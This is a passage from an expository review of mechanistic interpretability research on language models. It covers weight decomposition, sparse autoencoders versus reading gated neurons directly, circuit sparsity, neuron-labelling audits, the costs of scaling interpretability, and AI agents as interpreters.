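Each piece measures how much of the input lies along *v*꜀ and writes that amount along *u*꜀. For example, if *W* turns the input (*x*, *y*) into (2*x*, 3*y*), one piece could turn (*x*, *y*) into (2*x*, 0) and another could turn it into (0, 3*y*). For the input (1, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so removing it doesn't change the output.

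Any matrix can be split into pieces in infinitely many ways, so training uses two criteria to choose among them. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. In one version of the method, a small extra network predicts how necessary each piece is. The program then weakens the supposedly unnecessary pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. If the network handles colour and shape with separate weights, this training should favour one set of pieces for colour and another for shape.

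VPD, the method behind Linsefors's argument about superposition in MLP layers, belongs to this family. The pieces add up to the actual weights, so there is no remainder like the one an SAE leaves. But different starting points could lead to different pieces, and researchers also have to find out what each piece does, using the same tests they need for units.

### Where a dictionary still helps

Dictionaries are most useful to researchers who don't yet know which concepts to look for. A probe can only detect a concept that someone has thought of and collected examples for. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering which features exist, and probes or other supervised methods for investigating a known concept.

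In DeepMind's project, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and one of the best SAE entries for telling them apart seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the text that most strongly activated a probe.

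Researchers can also make a dictionary more reliable by selecting which entries to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable entries than an ordinary one and explained almost as much of the variation. This doesn't fix absorption, which could easily happen in the same way in every SAE.

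The case for dictionaries is strongest in the residual stream, which has no hidden units to read instead, and weaker in MLP layers. In image classifiers, people recognise patterns more easily with dictionary directions than with units, but circuits made of a language model's own units can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Units also need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and are the same in every analysis of the model.

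## Can the units of large language models be read directly?

Units are convenient to work with, but that matters little if nobody can say what they do, and the first attempts to explain them in language models went badly. In 2023, most of OpenAI's explanations of units in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, and the rater of Anthropic's one-layer transformer couldn't form a hypothesis about the median unit. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls that it found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

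Four studies from 2026 are far more positive. They use better tools to study newer models, whose units are also different, and most look at what a unit does to the model's output as well as what activates it.

### Units with a gate

Llama 3, Qwen3.6 and many other recent models use gated units, in a design called SwiGLU. Each unit has two sets of input weights, *g* (the gate) and *u* (usually called "up"). If *h* is the vector that enters the layer, the unit's activation is

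*a* = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The layer then adds *aw* to the residual stream, where *w* is the unit's column of W₂. Since *w* is the same for every text, the text determines only how much of *w* the unit adds and with which sign.

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second sum determines the sign:

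| Gate sum | After SiLU | Up sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −0.14 | −2 | 0.28 |

Unlike a ReLU unit, a gated unit can have strong positive or negative activations, and these two poles have opposite effects. If *w* makes the word "capital" more likely, −*w* makes it less likely. The poles can also respond to text about quite different things, since the texts only have to share whatever opens the gate. A single label for the whole unit could easily be wrong about one pole, and a list of the highest activations would leave out the negative pole entirely. Researchers therefore label the poles separately, as in L23/N8079−, the negative pole of unit 8,079 in layer 23.

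Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, who worked on units in the Anthropic Fellows Program, describe such a unit as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use units in this way and also to detect harmful text.

### Two hundred units for a verb

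If units were the wrong parts to study, even a simple behaviour should involve a huge number of them, and a learned dictionary should account for it with far fewer parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B using subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer the singular "does", even though the plural noun "managers" comes between the subject and the verb.

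The researchers ranked units by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject in the simplest case. They kept the top-ranked units working, fixed all the others at their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. If *m* is the score of the correct verb minus the score of its other form, then

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none)

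where *m*_none is the result with every unit fixed at its average. Suppose *m* is 4 in the full model, 0 with no units working and 3.8 with only the circuit working. The faithfulness is then 95%. In the reverse experiment, the researchers fixed the circuit and let all the other units work. If *m* is then 0.2, the rest of the layer units retain only 5% of the ability, so the circuit contains nearly all the units that matter.

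About 200 units gave near-perfect results in both experiments, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were no sparser. The attention layers kept running, so the 200 units don't produce agreement by themselves.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, and Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices of method. The first was to compare SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output. These are coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. Using the hidden units' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

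The second choice was integrated gradients, a way of estimating each unit's effect that is slow and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. If a unit's activation is *v* for one sentence and *v*′ for its counterpart, the estimate is

(*v* − *v*′) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

RelP calculates the gradient ∂*m*/∂*v* as if the attention weights and part of each nonlinear function were constants, so that contributions add up. It also halves the credit given to each of the two factors multiplied inside a gated unit, because their credits would otherwise add up to twice the product. For example, if the factors are 3 and 2, multiplying each by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. The researchers ran the final tests on the original model, so these approximations affect only which units they select.

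Sentences rarely come in matched pairs outside experiments, so the researchers also ranked units using one sentence at a time. The circuits built from units were still smaller than those built from the other options.

### From Dallas to Austin

A small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, since 200 units could produce a behaviour without any of them having a function people can describe. Arora and colleagues therefore examined how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

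For the Dallas question, their program picked out 257 units. Transluce had already generated descriptions of the units. The researchers chose 23 units with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by description into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find matching groups in a different model.

To check these labels, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected from its label. Scaling changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the one for the general idea of a state. Scaling one pole, L23/N8079−, was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found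 no task in GPT-2 XL where swapping a single unit was enough, although scaling a unit is a different intervention and may be stronger.

The researchers chose the 23 units because their descriptions made sense, and these are only 9% of the units the program selected. The other 234 may be harder to describe. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily. The connections are a bigger problem, because a circuit that preserved just over 80% of the behaviour in the agreement task had about 100,000 of them. Units are about as good as SAE features for tracing circuits, but a person would struggle to follow a full circuit made of either.

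### Where the 90% comes from

Cammarata makes a much broader claim about readable units in an October 2026 essay. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, in which roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to recursive generalization.

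The newer figure is much higher than the 1.7% from 2023, but the two come from different models, tools and ways of counting. The newer one is a share of poles, so it doesn't mean that 90% of units do only one thing. If 90% of poles have one job, and the two poles of a unit are independent in this respect, both poles have one job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of units. Most of those units could still have two jobs, one for each pole. Counting by pole is reasonable for gated units, since each pole has its own effect on the model.

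The result also depends on whether researchers count weak activations. One unit responds to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include stories about other voyages and mentions of steam engines and other technology of the period. Under a strict cut-off, it has one subject rather than several related ones. According to Cammarata, including weak activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a unit unintelligible. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active.

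The cut-off is commonly set either as a percentile of the unit's activations or as a fraction of its highest activation, and the two methods can give very different samples. Suppose a unit responds to the *Titanic*, which comes up at one token in 10,000. The top 3% of activations would cover 300 of every 10,000 tokens, and 299 of them would be about something else, even if the unit barely responded to them. A cut-off at half of the highest activation might leave only the token about the *Titanic*. Percentile cut-offs therefore make units with rare subjects look less selective than they are. Cammarata is wary of using one standard cut-off for all units and would rather rely on each unit's natural range.

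Even with a fixed cut-off, someone has to decide what counts as one job. A unit that responds to closely related idioms in two languages has either one job or two, depending on whether the languages matter. Faulty tools can also affect the count. The audit's tool sometimes listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* unit, but in these cases the next word was often "boat". The tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed this and made the unit look messier than it was. A judge that accepts loose connections would make units look tidier than they are, because it could link almost any two subjects.

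Cammarata advises against treating the score as precise and says the essay includes it partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. It is best read as an estimate that most poles have a recognisable subject when strongly active. Another team using different cut-offs could report a much lower figure for the same model, even if it interpreted every unit the same way.

### Removing the weak activations

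In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, measured how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs called experts. For each token, the model selects a few experts to use alongside a shared expert that is always active.

At every layer and for every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 units in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, for instance, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the probability of a correct token would typically have dropped from 50% to about 47%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which extends the test to 23 models, notes that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched.

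This is good evidence that most of the units active on a given token contribute little to predicting it. The researchers also found that units have most of their effect through the highest 3% and lowest 3% of their activations. A description of only these extremes can therefore capture most of what a unit does, which supports ignoring weak activations when labelling it.

Damage to a particular ability can raise average loss only slightly, because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. The paper includes an analysis of restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably those in which both sums are negative, as in the last row of the table of activations, where the result was only 0.28. If restoring them helps with reasoning, some weak activations matter more than the change in average loss suggests.

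### Colorado and tornadoes

For Goodfire's neuron atlas, Tigges and colleagues grouped each unit's strong activations into "modes" by their role in the network. Most units had only one mode or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also found some units they consider genuinely polysemantic.

One unit responds mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. Suppose tornadoes account for 1% of its strong activations. A random sample of 20 would then include no tornado texts about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and the label "Colorado" would look complete even though it doesn't cover them.

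It is debatable whether this unit has one function or two. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, so it would be easy to invent a single description that covers both. Tracing the unit's connections is a better way to decide. If the same earlier units drive both modes, and both modes affect the same later units, the modes probably belong to one computation. If the connections differ, the shared ending or landscape wouldn't explain much.

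This approach changes the meaning of "one job". In 2023, researchers mostly asked whether the texts that activated a unit shared a subject. Tigges and colleagues ask whether the unit plays a single role in the network, and treat similarity of subject as secondary. Unrelated subjects can share a role, and one subject can involve several, so a unit may count as polysemantic under one approach but not the other.

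### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether another model could use the descriptions that AI agents had written for the atlas.

In the detection test, the model used a description of a unit to predict whether the unit would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this comparison is easy because a random passage is unlikely to mention anything related to the unit's subject. To distinguish a Colorado unit from one that responds to western states in general, the test would need passages about Utah and Wyoming. OpenAI's 2023 scores had a similar weakness, which hid labels that were too broad.

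Simulation is more demanding. The model predicted the unit's activation at each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the unit these predictions could repair. For strong activations, the predictions recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover:

recovered share = (*L*_ablated − *L*_simulated) / (*L*_ablated − *L*_ceiling)

Here *L* is the loss, and the ceiling is the best result the method allows. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair would undo 0.08 of that. A score of 73% means the predictions undid about 0.058. The score is more informative than a correlation because it measures whether the description captures the part of the activation that the model uses. It is much less informative about weak activations, and the missing 27% could include rare modes.

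Finally, the model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A badly wrong description probably couldn't achieve this. But a description, like an optimised image, can correctly show what activates a unit most and still omit other things that activate it. The simulation and writing tests together provide the strongest evidence for these descriptions, since the first measures how useful they are to the model on real text and the second shows that they work on new text.

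### A unit for "John"

Descriptions of what activates a unit can also miss what the unit does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of unit 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" to the residual stream both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the Gospel of John. The unit looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, because the two topics are unrelated apart from the name.

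Transluce's automated description of this unit, which is based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. When the gate is open, the unit's activation is always negative, so it adds −*w*. Someone who interpreted *w* without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the unit makes "John" less likely. Labeling the unit correctly requires knowing both the usual sign of its activation and the effect of its output vector.

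To interpret output vectors, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced at Anthropic in July. It estimates which words a vector in the middle of a model makes more likely, after the later layers have processed it. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at one layer and the output is the stream at the end. The J-lens averages this table over a large number of tokens:

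*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer

word scores = *U* *J* *w*

The model uses the matrix *U* to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For a negative pole, *w* becomes −*w*.

An invented example shows why *J* is necessary. Suppose a unit writes *w* = (1, 0), "tea" has the output vector (1, 0) and "coffee" has (0, 1). Applying *U* directly gives "tea" a score of 1 and "coffee" a score of 0. But suppose later layers typically keep both coordinates and add twice the first to the second. Then *Jw* = (1, 2), so "tea" scores 1 and "coffee" scores 2. The unit mainly promotes "coffee", which we couldn't tell from *w* alone.

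The average can mislead because a vector's effects could cancel out if it makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half. Some tokens also contribute very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

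### Two concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to studying units, partly by switching units off and partly by moving their outputs to other layers. The first is that units respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

This result is consistent with many units having varied inputs. The "John" unit, for example, responds to computing and scripture but contributes one concept. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles, so they are different measurements. A unit that contributes one concept in one text and appears to contribute another in a different text wouldn't count as contributing both at once.

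The second objection is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, so researchers can't compare units in different layers. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds generally, researchers could find all the units that promote "John" by comparing output vectors across the model, without learning a separate dictionary for each layer. They could also follow long circuits more easily.

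The third objection is that facts seem to be spread over many units. This turned out to be largely true, because researchers usually had to change many units to make the model get a fact wrong. But these units generally represented concepts related to the fact, which fits Linsefors's suggestion that a model could represent a fact through a combination of units with simple meanings. Such combinations also make interpretation slower, because a reader who understands every unit still has to work out how they fit together.

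### What critics dispute

MIT Technology Review interviewed critics of Cammarata's essay in October 2026, before the two November papers appeared. Potts's objection that the essay was little more than a hunch was fair at the time, because its figures for language models came from preliminary audits. The objection applies less to the claim today, because Tigges and colleagues have since published tests that their descriptions could have failed. Those tests don't affect Hilton's estimate of how little people understand, which could be right even if every unit were readable.

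Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. A year earlier, Nanda and several colleagues had explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems, using experiments to measure progress. On this view, readable units matter if they help solve such problems, and even a very high share of readable units wouldn't show that they help.

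Cammarata replied to the critics that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that the news had limits and was not a full solution. Cammarata also accepted that it was still unclear how much combinations of units matter. This seems the most important open question, because labels for single units leave out whatever a layer encodes in their relative activations. Shone and Dunlap's result on facts shows that combinations are common. It suggests that they are often readable, but not that units account for everything the combinations represent.

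Another objection concerns the texts used in the experiments. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes both Goodfire publications but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on models whose architecture is secret. testingthewaters expects at least some of them to transfer, but adds that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations that a model's developers haven't seen. A label that works on ordinary text might fail in such situations, as labels for BERT's units did when researchers switched datasets. The text-writing test partly answers this objection because its passages are new, but a model writes them to fit the label. Prompts designed to break the label would be a better test.

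Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability products for language models and the life sciences, which customers have more reason to buy if models are readable. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Results from outside Goodfire are therefore especially valuable. Months before the essay appeared, Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, showed that units support sparse circuits. Shone and Dunlap's work came from a programme at Anthropic, whose own researchers had done much to popularise the alternative, sparse autoencoders. Both studies support the claim that units are worth studying directly, but neither repeats the audit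 behind the 90% figure.

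## Do the methods hold up as models grow?

The studies that read units directly in language models have covered models with up to about 35 billion weights, and the largest models have many times more. At that size, the units could become harder to read, or stay readable but become too numerous to follow.

### The case for studying large models

Small models are easier to study, but they may lack the abilities that make a large model dangerous, and researchers can't find the mechanism of an ability in a model that doesn't have it. Barez and colleagues warn of a widening "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. As models grow, they may reason in ways nobody can trace, or deceive people without anyone noticing.

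A small model and a large one may do the same thing in different ways. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando Monsonis and Nalmpantis found that smaller models have sets of units that track ranges of positions in a text, while larger models handle position less explicitly. Someone who had worked out how the small model tracks position would have to start again with the large one.

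Olah made an early case for scaling interpretability in 2021, in a text for a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. He argued that developers could test for the safety problems they anticipated but had no clear plan for the ones they didn't. Programmers catch unexpected faults in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and Olah hoped auditors could eventually read a network's weights the same way.

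Olah considered scale the main weakness of the circuits approach. The largest circuit reverse-engineered so far, for detecting curves, had about 50,000 weights, and researchers had explained about 30% of the units in InceptionV1, the best-understood network. Olah hoped that large models would have some structure that makes them simpler to describe, and gave fictional examples of what success might look like. In one, researchers discover that 0.1% of a model handles all its social reasoning, so auditors looking for deception can ignore the rest. In a model with a trillion weights, though, 0.1% is a billion weights, or 20,000 times the size of the curve circuit.

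Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that even partial understanding could settle disputes about how models will behave in new situations and give a clearer warning of trouble. He was especially keen on studying small parts of models without worrying much about whether the work will scale. That seems right for developing methods, but getting a warning about a particular large model still requires studying that model.

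The arguments that these methods won't scale are about cost, labour and concepts. A network that outperforms people at some task may do so with concepts that people don't have. More money and staff would help with cost and labour, but not necessarily with this problem.

### What it costs to label every unit

A gated unit has three weights for each dimension of the residual stream, two for input and one for output. If the stream has 10,000 dimensions, each unit has 30,000 weights. A model with a trillion weights, nearly all of them in MLP layers, would then have about 33 million units. Microscope covered hundreds of thousands of units, roughly as many as Qwen3-8B has on its own.

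If a person needs ten minutes to look at a unit's top examples and write a label, labeling 300,000 units would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Labeling 33 million units would take 2,750 years. A thousand people could finish in under three years, but the model would probably be obsolete by then.

Tests with paid participants are also expensive. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) estimates that testing how well people understand each of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) would cost about $25,000, or $3.57 per unit.

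Language models are much cheaper. Transluce's method costs about $0.046 per unit. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated the cost of explaining 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 at $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier automated methods would have cost about $200,000. Applying the same prices to units gives these totals:

| Method | Per unit | 300,000 units | 33 million units |
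|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with people | $3.57 | $1.1 million | $118 million |
| Earlier automated methods | $0.13 | $40,000 | $4.4 million |
| Transluce | $0.046 | $13,800 | $1.5 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.0057 | $1,700 | $187,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $260 | $29,000 |

Labelling each pole separately would double these figures, and running a trillion-weight model to collect the examples would add to them. The total would still be small for a company that can afford to train such a model.

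Cheap labels may be poor ones, however. Atkinson and Feucht note that in OpenAI's 2023 experiments, which scored explanations by simulation, the scores "plummet" as the model being explained gets larger. Labels also leave out the connections between units. There are more than 500 trillion pairs among 33 million units, and describing every pair at $0.046 would cost about $25 trillion. The units in most pairs hardly affect each other, so researchers need a way to find the units and connections that matter with little computation. The RACE method of Wang and colleagues helps find the units by ranking them. It uses only the model's ordinary forward calculation and takes about a hundredth of the computation of gradient-based methods.

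### Bigger image classifiers

Researchers had reasons to hope that bigger networks would be easier to interpret. A network with more units might not need to represent several features in the same unit. Networks that learn from more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognise.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked at least 84 units at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. As in the earlier tests on InceptionV1, participants saw reference images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

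When the reference images were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder.

The new photographs produced the most extreme activations in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance when the references were feature visualizations. People had understood what activates these units most, but not much about how the units normally behave.

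The poor result for ConvNeXt doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Cammarata's team that over 99% of its last-layer units were readable, because the two studies looked at different parts of the network. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled from many layers, including normalisation layers and the outputs of skip connections. In ConvNeXt, those outputs form a residual stream, and there is less reason to expect its coordinates to be meaningful than there is for hidden units. The comparison may also have favoured GoogLeNet, since they sampled only the last layer of each of its blocks. The largest network had only 13 times as many weights as the smallest, a narrow range by the standards of language models.

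### From nine networks to 835

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a new photograph *q*, let Δ(*q*) be its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

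*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)])

Here *q*⁺ is the photograph that activates the unit more, *q*⁻ is the other one, and σ converts any number into a probability. If both photographs resemble the references equally, *p* is 0.5. The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The researchers then used the scores to pick the easiest and hardest units among those nobody had tested. New participants found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder. This is a good test of the scores because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the human data.

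They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 classifiers, which would have cost over $1 billion with human participants. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers tended to have more readable units, as the superposition hypothesis would predict, though wider layers may also differ in other ways.

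The researchers also followed one network through training. Its average score rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. They suspect that more complex detectors, which are harder to recognise, replaced simple ones such as those for colours.

This is some evidence that better networks use less familiar concepts, but DreamSim measures only how similar images look. A unit for V shapes could respond to a fox's face, the front of a car and a jet of flame. These look very different, so the unit could get a low score even though people can describe it in two words. A lower score may therefore mean that a unit is more abstract rather than impossible to understand.

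### Units that different models share

Results for language models are more mixed. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for units that recur in separately trained models, since these are unlikely to be quirks of one training run. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models of similar size. They matched a unit in one model to a unit in the other if each was the one whose activations correlated most strongly with the other's.

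The number of shared units *R* grew with the total number of units *N* as

*R* = *cN*^α

where *c* is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million units. If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many units has about 10.5 times as many shared ones (50^0.6), so their share of the total falls by almost four-fifths. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

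The shared units also became more selective. In larger language models, their output vectors each pointed more clearly towards a small set of words, while the other units showed little selectivity at any size. For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a unit's top images showed a single coherent feature. As the models grew, it found one more often for shared units and less often for the rest.

Some shared units are very precise. Dravid and colleagues used one from a model with 6.9 billion weights to pick out JavaScript from code in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unshared unit that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. In larger models, a larger share of the shared units' strongest activations came from code and mathematics, so many of these units would be hard to find in a small model.

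Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a network spending a limited budget. Suppose the *r*-th most important feature has importance *w*ᵣ, proportional to *r*^(−β), and *s*ᵣ measures how cleanly a single unit isolates it. The network maximises

Σᵣ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σᵣ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*

where κ*N* is the total budget. The logarithm means that isolating a feature brings diminishing returns. A larger network therefore spends part of its extra budget on making important features cleaner and part on isolating new ones. The number of clearly isolated features grows as *N*^(1/β), so β = 5/3 would give the exponent of 0.6.

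This calculation assumes superposition at every size, so its agreement with the data doesn't show that superposition is the cause. The unshared units may also be more readable than they seem. The measure for language models compares a unit's output vector with word vectors, ignoring what later layers do to it. A readable unit may also have no exact match in another network, for example if the two networks have curve detectors at different orientations.

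Many very large models are mixtures of experts, so the units inside experts are especially important. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) compared these units with those in ordinary ("dense") models, using probes restricted to a few units at a time. The experts' units were less polysemantic, and the difference grew as models used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

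inneratom-ai found that part of this apparent tidiness can come from the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. If a router sent an expert only text about chess, every unit in that expert would seem to be about chess. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the units look almost as selective. A label based on the tokens that an expert receives can still be accurate in normal use, but an explanation of the model would have to include the router's choices.

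### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues kept a fixed number of units active in one model and found that its loss rose by 2.9%. In November 2026, inneratom-ai instead fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many units a model must keep for each token to stay within that limit. The study covered 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with 270 million to 35 billion weights.

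In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. The difference was greatest in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google:

| | Smallest (270 million weights) | Largest (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Total units | about 37,000 | about 1.33 million |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Number needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 |

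The total number of units grew 36-fold, while the share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number needed therefore rose about 20-fold (36 × 21.5 / 37.9). It would have stayed at 14,000 only if the largest model had needed about 1% of its units.

The increase was smaller in the other families: 6.1-fold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. The models in these families also varied less in size. The largest Granite model had four times as many weights as the smallest, compared with 100 times in Gemma 3.

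The falling share of active units suggests that larger models are sparser, which should help researchers study one unit or one narrow behaviour. But the number of active units rises, which makes a whole prediction harder to explain. At one second per unit, a person would need about four hours to read the active units behind one token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 79 hours in the largest. These estimates assume that every unit already has a perfect label, and they exclude the time needed to work out how the units interact.

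These figures probably overstate how many units matter. The test keeps the strongest activations, which aren't always the ones with the most effect, and sets the others to zero instead of their averages. The share of units kept also depends heavily on how they are ranked. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied keeps about 18% of its active units under their layer-by-layer rule, counting the shared expert. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active units together, 12% were enough.

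A fixed percentage limit is also stricter for a better model. If a small model has a loss of 3.0 and a large one has a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.087 for the small model and 0.058 for the large one. The stricter limit could account for some of the increase in the number of units.

The study measures how many units a model needs, not how many are readable, despite its title's claim that language models "are not already clean". Even if Cammarata is right that about 90% of poles have one main job, the largest models would still be too big to read unit by unit. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

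### AI agents as interpreters

No person can read hundreds of thousands of activations per token, so researchers are handing more of the work to AI agents that run their own experiments. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent proposes an explanation of a sparse-autoencoder feature and generates test cases for it (24 by default), including adversarial ones designed to break the explanation. The agent then revises the explanation using a language model's criticism, aiming for at least 80% accuracy on the tests.

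It is hard to know whether an agent's explanation of a real model is right, because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 84 small circuits with known functions. Other researchers had compiled these circuits with Tracr from programs for tasks such as counting or sorting, then retrained them to make their weights more like those of ordinary models.

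The agent received the circuit and example inputs and outputs. For each of the 163 components, it recorded observations, formed a hypothesis and wrote code to test the hypothesis by intervening on that component. If the test refuted the hypothesis, the agent tried another. At the end, it assigned each component to one of five categories, described each component's role and described the whole circuit's task.

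| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, and an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components.

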